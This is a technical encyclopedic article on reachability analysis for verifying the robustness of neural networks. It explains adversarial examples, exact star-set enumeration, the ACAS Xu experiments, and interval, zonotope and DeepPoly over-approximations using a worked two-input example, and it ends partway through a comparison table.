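# Reachability analysis of neural networks and the limits of its robustness guarantees

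## Perturbations, reachable sets and what a robustness guarantee says

Reachability analysis of a neural network computes every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs, or a simpler set that encloses all those outputs. It is most often used to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to an input, such as a slight alteration of the pixels in a photograph, will change the network's decision. The method belongs to formal verification, which proves properties of programs and circuits mathematically. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do, but it holds only for one network, one set of inputs and one stated property.

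### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the decision. Many networks end with a softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so an analysis of the decision can ignore softmax and use the raw scores.

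A neural network passes its input through a series of layers to produce the scores. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function σ, which together turn an input x into σ(Wx + b). The step Wx + b is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z) for each number z, so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero. Without activation functions, the layers would combine into a single affine function, which would be easy to analyse. The ReLU's kink at zero makes the network expressive but also causes most of the difficulty in analysing it. Bollig shows two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first has only 1, -1 and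 0 as weights and computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is much harder to tell what it computes.

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the ideal of proving a classifier correct unrealistic, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, and people train networks for exactly the tasks they cannot define. Robustness needs no such definition, because it only compares the decision on one input with the decisions on nearby inputs.

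Interest in robustness goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, deliberately chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction, and named the altered images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation that starts from a linear score, a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size a. Shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by ε·a·n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. For an MNIST handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.5 and ε = 0.1 would move the score by about 39.

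Goodfellow and colleagues took the gradient of a deep network's training loss with respect to the input and moved each pixel up or down by ε, according to the gradient's sign. This "fast gradient sign method" takes little more computation than one run of the network. At ε = 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. On a photograph, steps of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the network's decision.

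The set of inputs under study is the perturbation set, X. It usually contains every input that differs from a given input c by at most ε in each coordinate. This set is a box, also called the ball of radius ε around c in the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) notes that this norm is popular partly because it leads to linear constraints. That is a reason of convenience, and a proof about X does not establish whether the box contains the changes that matter in practice.

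### The reachable set and the margin

The reachable set f(X) is the set of all outputs f(x) for x in X. A verification problem consists of X, the network and a region of acceptable outputs, and the property holds if f(X) lies inside that region. For robustness, the acceptable region is the set of outputs in which the correct class has the highest score.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A network is locally robust at c, for a given ε, if the margin stays positive on the whole of X. This property is local, so a network can be robust around one image and fail around another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) requires only that the decision on every x match the decision on c, so a network that gives c and every other x in X the same wrong label counts as robust. The margin definition excludes this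 case because it uses the score of the correct class.

A network small enough to work through by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between -1 and 1, so X is the box of radius 1 around (0, 0). Its layers are:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- class B scores y = h1 + h2, and class A scores a constant 2.5

The correct class is A, and the property holds if A wins on the whole square. At the centre, y is 0 and A wins easily. The input (0, 1) gives z1 = 1 and z2 = -1, so y = 1. The input (1, 0) gives z1 = z2 = 1, so y = 2. An exact calculation shows that the largest value of y on the square is 2, so A always wins by at least 0.5. If A's score were 1.5 instead, (1, 0) would be a counterexample, meaning an input in X on which the property fails.

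The width of the reachable set measures sensitivity. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) defines the reachability diameter as the difference between the highest and lowest values that some function of the outputs takes on X, and ranks a network as more robust than another if its diameter is smaller. In the example, y ranges over [0, 2], so the width is 2. For a network that outputs a steering angle or a price, this width may be the most useful thing to know. For a classifier, the width alone does not determine whether the predicted class can change. It is 2 whether A scores 2.5 or 1.5, but A always wins only if it scores 2.5. To check whether the class can change, Ruan and colleagues apply their method to the rival's score minus the correct class's score, which is the margin with its sign reversed.

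Bounding each class's score separately can also fail to detect robustness. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tests robustness by checking that the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. This condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Suppose an input x ranges from 0 to 10, and the correct class scores x + 1 while the only other class scores x. The score ranges [1, 11] and [0, 10] overlap, so the test fails, but the margin between the scores is always exactly 1 because they rise and fall together. Bounding the margin directly avoids this problem.

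### Why tests and attacks cannot prove robustness

Testing individual inputs is an alternative to reachability analysis, but there can be far too many to test them all. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of the digit 8 in which 84 pixels may brighten by varying amounts. With 64-bit numbers, a complete test would have to cover more than 10^1154 versions of the image.

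Random sampling is a poor way to find misclassified inputs, even in two dimensions. If A's score in the example is 1.999, class B wins on about one four-thousandth of the square, and a thousand random samples have about a 78% chance of all missing that region. Sampling does worse in higher dimensions, because random changes tend to cancel in a weighted sum while an adversary's changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise from the ε-box, and these still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of fast-gradient images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

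An attack searches for a bad input instead of sampling. Finding one disproves robustness, but failing to find one shows very little. Ruan and colleagues write that such methods are "not able to conclude the nonexistence" of adversarial examples. In the example network, suppose A's score stays at 1.5 and a gradient search starts at (-0.5, 0). Both z1 and z2 are negative there, so both ReLUs output zero, y is flat, and the gradient gives no direction to move in. The search stops without finding the counterexample at (1, 0). Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is linear up to its last step, but the method has no such guarantee for networks with ReLU layers.

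A finite number of runs can still yield a proof if the method also bounds the outputs for the inputs between those it runs. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, cut X into small boxes and run the network once at the centre of each. They then compute, layer by layer, a bound on how far the output can move within a box of that size, which they call maximum sensitivity. The outputs at the centres, each widened by its bound, together contain f(X). The method's weakness is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten slices along each axis means 100 boxes for two inputs and 10^784 for an MNIST digit.

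Most later methods pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once. Gehr and colleagues start with a geometric shape that contains every brightened version of the 8, and replace each layer with a version that operates on shapes. They then check whether every point in the final shape gives the class "8". In their example, one pass was enough to prove that a convolutional network, the standard type for images, classified all the brightened images correctly.

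### Three verdicts

Computing f(X) exactly for a ReLU network is possible but can require a great deal of computation, so most methods approximate it. An over-approximation contains the whole reachable set and may include outputs that cannot occur, while an inner approximation contains only reachable outputs but may miss some. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020) compute both in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, and observe that an ordinary attack finds a single point of the reachable set, whereas an inner approximation finds a whole region.

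A verifier, the program that runs the analysis, returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". The table compares some possible approximations of B's score with A's score. The true range of B's score is [0, 2] in every case.

| What the analysis knows about B's score | A's score | Verdict | What is actually the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation [0, 2.2] | 2.5 | proved | A always wins |
| Over-approximation [0, 3] | 2.5 | unknown | A always wins |
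| Over-approximation [0, 3] | 1.5 | unknown | B wins at (1, 0) |
| Inner approximation [0, 1.8] | 1.5 | violated | B wins at (1, 0) |
| Inner approximation [0, 1.2] | 1.5 | unknown | B wins at (1, 0) |
| Inner approximation [0, 1.8] | 2.5 | unknown | A always wins |

If a set contains every possible output and no bad output, then no bad output is possible. Xiang and colleagues state this as a lemma, and the "proved" verdict rests on it. But an enclosure that contains some bad outputs does not show that the network can produce one. The enclosure [0, 3] crosses A's score whether that score is 2.5 or 1.5. The values above 2.5 are an artefact of the approximation, whereas y can actually exceed 1.5, but the enclosure is the same in both cases. This is why *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks that control physical systems, labels such a result "inconclusive" and adds that it does not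 imply the system is unsafe. An enclosure proves that a bad output is possible only if it lies entirely on the wrong side of the boundary, in which case every input is a counterexample.

Sampling also cannot establish robustness when an enclosure crosses the boundary. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) plots 5,000 random outputs of a network, all of which fall inside an enclosure made of 100 rectangles, as they must if the enclosure is correct. The empty space between these outputs and the edge of the enclosure may be unreachable, or the sample may have missed it.

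An inner approximation contains only reachable outputs, so a single one beyond the boundary disproves robustness. It cannot prove robustness, because it may leave out other reachable outputs that cross the boundary. A program that can return both "proved" and "violated" must therefore either compute the reachable set exactly or be able to both enclose the set and find real points in it.

### Soundness and completeness

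A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A method that makes a single over-approximation and stops is sound but incomplete, while an exact method is, in theory, both sound and complete.

The meaning of "violated" varies. Liu and colleagues allow an incomplete solver to return it as soon as the over-approximation leaves the acceptable region, and they warn that the property may still hold. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise say that a negative result may need a further check on whether the counterexample is real. The stricter convention, under which "violated" always comes with a concrete input, is much more useful because anyone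 can check the verdict by running the network once on that input. A "proved" verdict can't be checked so quickly, so anyone who relies on it is trusting the verifier.

The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this asymmetry. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each problem as a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is one image with one value of ε. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

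### Where the approach came from

Reachability analysis predates its use on neural networks. Control engineers use it to determine which states a machine can get into, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes two kinds of reachable set. A forward reachable set contains the states the machine can reach over time from its possible initial states. A backward reachable set contains the states that could lead to a target, such as a collision. Analyzing a classifier resembles computing a forward reachable set, with layers in place of time steps.

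Reachability analysis of neural networks also grew out of abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that replaces the individual values in a program with simple sets containing them and runs the program on those sets. Gehr and colleagues took their shapes and their layer-by-layer procedure from it.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* was an early attempt in 2010, but research on the subject began to grow quickly around 2017. That year Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a constraint solver for ReLU networks, and used it on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property they checked concerned the network's output when the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and much slower. In the same year, Xiang and colleagues applied reachable sets, an idea from control engineering, to neural networks. AI2 followed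 in 2018 with results on convolutional networks of up to 53,000 neurons. Several early reachability methods enclosed a network's outputs in a box. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, early attempts to combine such analyses with a model of the network's surroundings often suffered from large over-approximation errors.

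## Computing the reachable set exactly

The reachable set of a ReLU network can be computed with no over-approximation error. Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is affine on any set of inputs where no ReLU's input changes sign. An exact method splits the perturbation set into pieces of this kind and computes the outputs of each piece. The union of these outputs is the reachable set. The approach also works for other piecewise affine layers, such as max pooling, which keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values, but it does not work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

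### Propagating star sets

The method needs a description of sets that stays cheap to update through many layers. The usual choice is the star set, which contains all points of the form

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

where c is the centre, v1 to vm are vectors, and the coefficients α1 to αm satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For a box of radius ε around an image, c is the image, each pixel has its own vector, and the inequalities keep every coefficient between -ε and ε.

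In 2019 Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, published an exact algorithm that passes star sets through a network layer by layer. Each layer takes four steps:

1. **Affine map.** The algorithm multiplies the centre and all the vectors by the weight matrix W, then adds the bias b to the centre. The coefficients and their inequalities stay the same.
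2. **Ranges.** For each neuron i, linear programs find the lowest and highest value of its input zi on the star. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it efficiently. If zi is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If zi is never positive, the whole star goes to step 4.
3. **Split.** If zi can take both signs, the neuron is unstable. The algorithm copies the star, adds the condition zi ≥ 0 to one copy and zi ≤ 0 to the other. Since zi is a constant plus a weighted sum of the coefficients, each condition is just one more linear inequality.
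4. **Projection.** The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so in the negative copy the algorithm sets entry i of the centre and of every vector to zero.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 for every neuron in the layer, on every piece that exists by then. A split at one neuron often fixes the sign of another, so splitting at the second neuron would produce an empty copy. A linear program detects the empty copy by finding that its inequalities have no solution, and the algorithm drops it.

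After the last layer, the algorithm checks each piece against the decision boundary. For each rival class, it adds the inequality "the rival's score is at least the correct class's score" to the piece's constraints and looks for coefficients that satisfy them all. If there are none for any piece or rival, the network is robust on X. If there are some, they identify a counterexample. The layers don't change a point's coefficients, so combining these with the original star's centre and vectors gives the input that produces the bad output.

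### The example network

The example network's square of inputs, written as a star, has centre (0, 0), vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients equal to x1 and x2. The affine map z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 - x2 changes the vectors to (1, 1) and (1, -1). The square becomes the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2).

Both z1 and z2 range from -2 to 2 on the diamond, so both neurons are unstable. Splitting the diamond at z1 = 0 and then at z2 = 0 gives four pieces, one for each sign pattern. These pieces correspond to the four triangles formed by the diagonals of the original square.

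| z1 | z2 | Part of the square | Values of (h1, h2) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | right | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2·x1 |
| positive | negative | top | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | x1 + x2 |
| negative | positive | bottom | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | x1 - x2 |
| negative | negative | left | the point (0, 0) | 0 |

The two segments and the point lie on the edge of the triangle, so the reachable set of the hidden layer is the triangle h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0, h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Class B's score, y = h1 + h2, is therefore at most 2, which proves the margin of 0.5 given earlier. The margin reaches this minimum along the whole right edge of the square, where x1 = 1.

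### Polytopes and hybrid zonotopes

Ordinary polytopes, which are regions with flat faces, can represent the same pieces. A polytope stored as a list of inequalities is easy to split, but applying an affine map to it requires a slow conversion between inequalities and corner points (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020, *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*). Star sets avoid this conversion because their inequalities constrain the coefficients, which the map does not change.

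In *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) store the set's corners and record which edges and faces contain them. Their program can then determine whether a neuron splits the set by checking the sign of zi at each corner, without solving a linear program. This works well when only a few input values vary, but a box around a full MNIST digit has 2^784 corners, which is too many to store.

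A single hybrid zonotope can represent the whole reachable set. It is a zonotope with extra vectors whose factors must be -1 or 1, plus linear equations that tie the factors together. Each unstable ReLU contributes one of these two-valued factors, which records whether its input is above or below zero. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, use hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets for networks with memory. Checking the set against a boundary still requires searching through the cases these factors encode. Zhang and Xu let the user limit the number of two-valued factors, but the remaining neurons are then over-approximated.

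### The ACAS Xu experiments

Most evidence on exact analysis comes from the small networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal manoeuvre advice. Its designers computed a 2-gigabyte table of the right advice for each situation, then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in 3 megabytes. The compression loses some detail, so the networks need to be checked for correct behaviour. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and one output for each of five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest. One requirement, Property 3, is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft approaches head-on.

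Tran and colleagues ran their star-set algorithm on 17 combinations of a network and a property, using 90 processor cores. It proved all 17, taking between 6 and 1,481 seconds. Reluplex, the constraint solver from 2017, took between 42 and 5,986 seconds, and an exact method based on polytopes exceeded its one-hour limit on seven of the 17. The star-set method was on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex, but much of that advantage came from the hardware, because Reluplex could use only one core. In the case they timed on a single core, star sets took 790 seconds and Reluplex 653. With ten cores, the star-set time fell to 80 seconds. The method suits parallel computing because each piece can be processed independently.

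In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a later version of the program, which solved fewer linear programs, on property 3 with four cores. It took 1,371 seconds to check all 45 networks, while Reluplex took 28,454. Both tools found that 42 networks satisfy the property and three violate it.

The results for property 2 are harder to interpret. The 2019 results list it as proved on five networks for which Bak and colleagues report violations. Reluplex agreed with the star-set method in 2019, so the two studies most likely checked different input ranges or conditions under the same name.

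### Faster enumeration

Bak and colleagues built a faster exact analysis into a tool called nnenum. They measured each improvement on 180 problems (properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks), with a limit of ten minutes per problem. A program that advanced all pieces together solved about 90 problems. Following each piece to the output before starting the next raised this to about 120, mainly because the program could stop as soon as it found a violation.

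Most of the other improvements reduce the number of linear programs that nnenum has to solve. It carries one concrete point along with each piece. If zi is positive at that point, nnenum only has to check whether zi can also be negative, which takes one linear program instead of two. It also keeps a zonotope around each piece, because the range of zi over a zonotope can be computed with a simple sum. If zi has only one sign over the zonotope, no linear program is necessary. With these two changes, nnenum solved about 145 problems. Bak and colleagues then computed the ranges for a whole layer before splitting, so that both halves could reuse any sign already determined, and shrank the zonotope after every split. The final version, running on 12 threads of a laptop, solved all 180.

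None of this reduces the number of pieces. On property 9, nnenum and the older NNV program both processed 338,600 pieces, but nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576.

Exact enumeration can also do unnecessary work on easy problems. Property 1 requires that one output stay below 1,500, and on the first network that output never exceeds 1. Neurify, a tool that starts with a rough enclosure, proved the property for this network in 0.1 seconds, while nnenum's exact mode took 10 seconds to visit every piece. Bak's project page *nnenum* describes a version that combines enclosures with splitting and is still complete.

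The current version of NNV, described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), extends star sets to video and to graph neural networks. Its exact mode still often runs out of time on ACAS Xu. With 15 minutes per problem, it proved property 3 on 8 of 20 instances, found violations on 3 and ran out of time on 9. For property 4 the counts were 9, 3 and 8. nnenum's exact mode had settled property 3 on every network in at most 12 seconds, so the running time of exact analysis depends heavily on the implementation and not only on the number of pieces. Ladner and colleagues report that at the 2026 verification competition, NNV chose between exact analysis and over-approximation based on each benchmark's size and complexity.

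### All the violating inputs

An exact reachable set is most useful when a property fails, because the star-set method can then return every counterexample, whereas an attack or a constraint solver typically returns one. Each final piece has its own list of inequalities on the coefficients, and the last check adds the condition for a bad output. Together with the centre and vectors of the original star, this longer list describes exactly the inputs in the piece that violate the property.

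Suppose class A's score in the example network is 1.5 instead of 2.5. Class B then wins wherever y exceeds 1.5. This happens where x1 > 0.75 in the right-hand part of the square, where x1 + x2 > 1.5 in the top part, and where x1 - x2 > 1.5 in the bottom part. The left-hand part contains no violations. These three regions cover about 14% of the square, and every point outside them is safe. The single counterexample (1, 0) does not show how much of the square is unsafe.

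Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on an ACAS Xu network with a property they chose so that it would fail. The reachable set consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which reached the forbidden outputs. Once the reachable set was available, constructing the complete set of violating inputs from those 60 stars took 0.99 seconds. They suggest drawing training examples from such sets. Storing the reachable set also saves a lot of time when checking further properties on the same inputs, because computing it took about 95% of the total time on average.

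A program must enumerate every piece to find all the violations, so one that stops at the first violation doesn't compute the complete set. On property 7, whose perturbation set is the entire input space, nnenum explored hundreds of millions of pieces before it found its first violation.

### How the number of pieces grows

Each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, so k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k pieces. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so the limit is about 2 × 10^90 if all of them are unstable. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no implementation is likely to avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

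When a network has few inputs, geometry gives a much lower limit. A neuron in the first layer changes sign along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, even though three neurons have eight sign patterns. In general, n flat boundaries cut d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

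regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of n. For a fixed d, this grows like n^d. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that a neuron in a later layer also has a flat boundary within each region that the earlier layers have produced. So every hidden layer can cut each existing region into at most that many parts again. A network with ℓ layers, the last of which is purely affine, has ℓ-1 hidden layers, and multiplying their contributions gives a limit of order n^((ℓ-1)d). This limits the number of sign patterns, and hence the number of linear regions, since neighbouring patterns sometimes share the same affine function.

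For ACAS Xu, with n = 50, d = 5 and six hidden layers, the full sum gives a bound of about 2 × 10^38 pieces, but the actual numbers are far smaller. Bak and colleagues found 484,555 pieces for property 2 on one of the networks, a case that no tool in an earlier comparison had solved. They processed all the pieces in 11 minutes on one thread of a laptop and in about 15 seconds on a 48-core server.

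Hanin and Rolnick offer a reason for the gap. For networks with random weights, they prove that the average number of sign patterns per unit of input volume is at most (T·N)^d / d!, where N is the total number of neurons and T depends on the distribution of the weights and biases. The exponent does not depend on the number of layers. To create more regions, a neuron would have to switch on and off many times across the input space, which takes large or finely coordinated weights. They also trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near N²/2 and changed little during training. For three layers of 20 neurons, N²/2 is 1,800, whereas the worst-case limit on a plane is 9.4 million.

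These counts are less reassuring for images because they cover only two-dimensional slices of the input space. The average bound still has the input dimension as its exponent, and a perturbation set that lets all 784 pixels of a digit vary can cross far more boundaries than any plane through the set.

The size of the perturbation set matters as well, because a neuron causes a split only if its boundary passes through the set. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a randomly initialised network the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. A small enough box around an input may therefore contain a single piece. As ε grows, the box reaches more boundaries and the places where they cross.

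If the input set in the example network is a box of radius ε around (0.5, 0) instead of the original square, z1 and z2 both stay positive while ε is below 0.25, so there is one piece. Between 0.25 and 0.5, each neuron's boundary cuts off one corner of the box, which makes three pieces. Above 0.5, the box contains the point where the boundaries cross, so all four sign patterns occur.

Yang and colleagues measured the same effect on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, by varying the colour values of a single pixel. At ε = 0.02 their method produced 42,931 output sets in 49 seconds. At ε = 0.06 it produced 766,849, and at ε = 0.10 it produced 2,722,864 in 49 minutes.

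Exact analysis reaches its limit much sooner when every pixel may vary. Tran and colleagues sought the largest ε for which they could prove robustness for an image of the digit 1. For a network of only 140 neurons, the exact method succeeded at ε = 0.0058, about one and a half steps on a scale of 255 grey levels, and ran out of memory beyond that. For four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it did not finish within an hour. Bak and colleagues also ran nnenum successfully on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs when the perturbation was small enough. They still consider enumeration the wrong approach for such networks and recommend over-approximation with refinement.

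## Enclosing the reachable set with simpler shapes

Over-approximation methods carry a single set through the network instead of splitting it. At each unstable neuron, they replace the bent graph of the ReLU with a simpler region that contains it, which makes the set larger than the true reachable set. All the methods in this section are sound, but they can all return "unknown" for a robust network. They differ in how much information they keep about how neurons vary together, and keeping more generally takes more computation.

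### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, so its sets are boxes. For an affine layer, a program can write each interval as a centre c plus or minus a radius r. The new centres are Wc + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

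In the example network, the bounds are [-2, 2] for z1 and z2, [0, 2] for h1 and h2, and [0, 4] for y. The upper bound on y exceeds class A's score of 2.5, so the verdict is "unknown", although y's true maximum is 2.

A box does not capture how neurons depend on each other, and this causes errors even in affine layers. Suppose a network applies the example's first step, which turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 - x2), twice with no ReLUs. The result is (2·x1, 2·x2), and each entry ranges over [-2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [-4, 4], which is twice as wide, because it treats the x2 in x1 + x2 and the x2 in x1 - x2 as unrelated, although the two cancel. The ratio doubles with each further pair of layers, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range. This is called the wrapping effect, a term from dynamical systems. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024)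 proves that interval bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the true range does not grow at all.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this loss in networks without activation functions. It defines tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains the outputs, divided by the width of the box that layer-by-layer propagation gives. The two layers above have a tightness of 0.5. Tightness is 1 for every input box only if the signs of the weights follow a very regular pattern. If two such layers combine into a d × d matrix, only 2d - 1 of its d² signs can vary freely, which is 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100.

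### Zonotopes

A zonotope records some of the dependence between neurons. It describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of factors e1, e2, …, each between -1 and 1, and all the neurons share the same factors. Affine layers work as they do for star sets and add no approximation error. Zonotopes therefore give the correct range [-2, 2] in the two-layer example above.

The ReLU introduces the error. Gehr and colleagues built AI2 on zonotopes and handled unstable neurons with a general-purpose operation that joins two sets into one zonotope. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues described this operation as slow and imprecise. Their verifier, DeepZ, replaces it with a rule designed for the ReLU.

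The rule needs the range [l, u] of the neuron's input z, where l is negative and u is positive. On this range, the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u - l). It lies above the parallel line through the origin. DeepZ takes the line halfway between them and adds a new factor e, between -1 and 1, to cover the distance to either side:

h = λ·z + μ + μ·e, with λ = u/(u - l) and μ = -u·l/(2(u - l))

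The offset and the new error term have the same size, μ, which is positive because l is negative. Parallelograms with other slopes would also contain the graph. Their area is (1 - s)·u·(u - l) for a slope s below λ and s·(-l)·(u - l) for a slope above it. As s increases, the first expression shrinks and the second grows, so the area is smallest at λ.

In the example network, l = -2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ and μ are both 0.5:

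- h1 = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
- h2 = 0.5·(x1 - x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4
- y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The x2 terms cancel, which they could not do with intervals, and the computed range of y is [-1, 3]. y cannot be negative, since it is a sum of two ReLU outputs. The range includes negative values because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so an upper end 2 above the centre implies a lower end 2 below it. The upper end of 3 still exceeds 2.5, so the verdict is again "unknown".

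Each unstable neuron adds one factor, so every later affine layer multiplies one more vector by its weights. The analysis takes roughly as much computation as running the network once per factor, and an MNIST digit starts with 784 factors if every pixel can vary. DeepZ also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). It encloses the curve between two parallel lines through its end points, whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at those points.

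### Linear bounds carried back to the input

DeepPoly, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, stores an interval and two linear functions for each neuron. One function is never above the neuron's value, and the other is never below it. CROWN, a method from 2018, uses the same kind of linear bounds.

An affine layer again causes no error. For an unstable neuron, the upper bound is the line u(z - l)/(u - l), which is also the top of the zonotope's parallelogram. The lower bound is α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), DeepPoly sets α to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the bounds. This is 1 if u is larger than -l, and 0 if u is smaller.

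To bound an output, the program works backwards and replaces each neuron with its bound until only the inputs remain. A neuron with a positive coefficient needs its upper bound if the aim is an upper bound on the output, and a neuron with a negative coefficient needs its lower bound. In the example:

1. y = h1 + h2
2. y ≤ 0.5·(z1 + 2) + 0.5·(z2 + 2) = 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 2
3. y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Substituting all the way back tightens the bound. If the program stopped at step 2 and used z1 ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 2, it would get y ≤ 4, the same bound that intervals give. Step 3 instead replaces z1 + z2 with 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2.

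The lower bound depends on α. With α = 0 for both neurons, y is at least 0. With α = 1, it is at least z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as -2. The two areas are equal here, so DeepPoly's rule does not determine which α to use. The ReLU is never below either line, so both choices are valid, but the program has to choose one line per neuron.

The backward substitution requires a lot of computation. In a network with L layers of n neurons, each step back for a whole layer multiplies two n × n matrices, and later layers need more steps, so the whole analysis takes on the order of L²·n³ operations. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, which combines this substitution with the faster interval analysis.

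### Approximate star sets

Star sets can keep both lower bounds at once. The approximate version of the star-set method by Tran and colleagues encloses an unstable neuron with three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

Together they form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on this range. This enclosure is called the triangle relaxation. Its area is -u·l/2, half that of DeepZ's parallelogram.

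The program stores the network's state as a single star. Each unstable neuron adds a coefficient for its output h and the three inequalities above, and affine layers leave the inequalities unchanged. For an ACAS Xu network, the star has at most 305 coefficients and 910 inequalities, whereas exact analysis could in principle produce 2^300 stars. But finding a neuron's range requires solving linear programs, which grow as more neurons add inequalities.

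In the example, the triangle gives y the range [0, 3]. The minimum is correct, but the maximum depends only on the upper lines, which are the same as in zonotopes and DeepPoly, so the maximum is also the same and the verdict remains "unknown".

The second lower inequality helped considerably in a comparison that Tran and colleagues published in 2019. They ran the three kinds of enclosure on the same 17 ACAS Xu cases that their exact method had proved. The table shows how many cases they failed to prove with each enclosure.

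| Property | Cases | Unproved with zonotopes (DeepZ) | Unproved with DeepPoly | Unproved with stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
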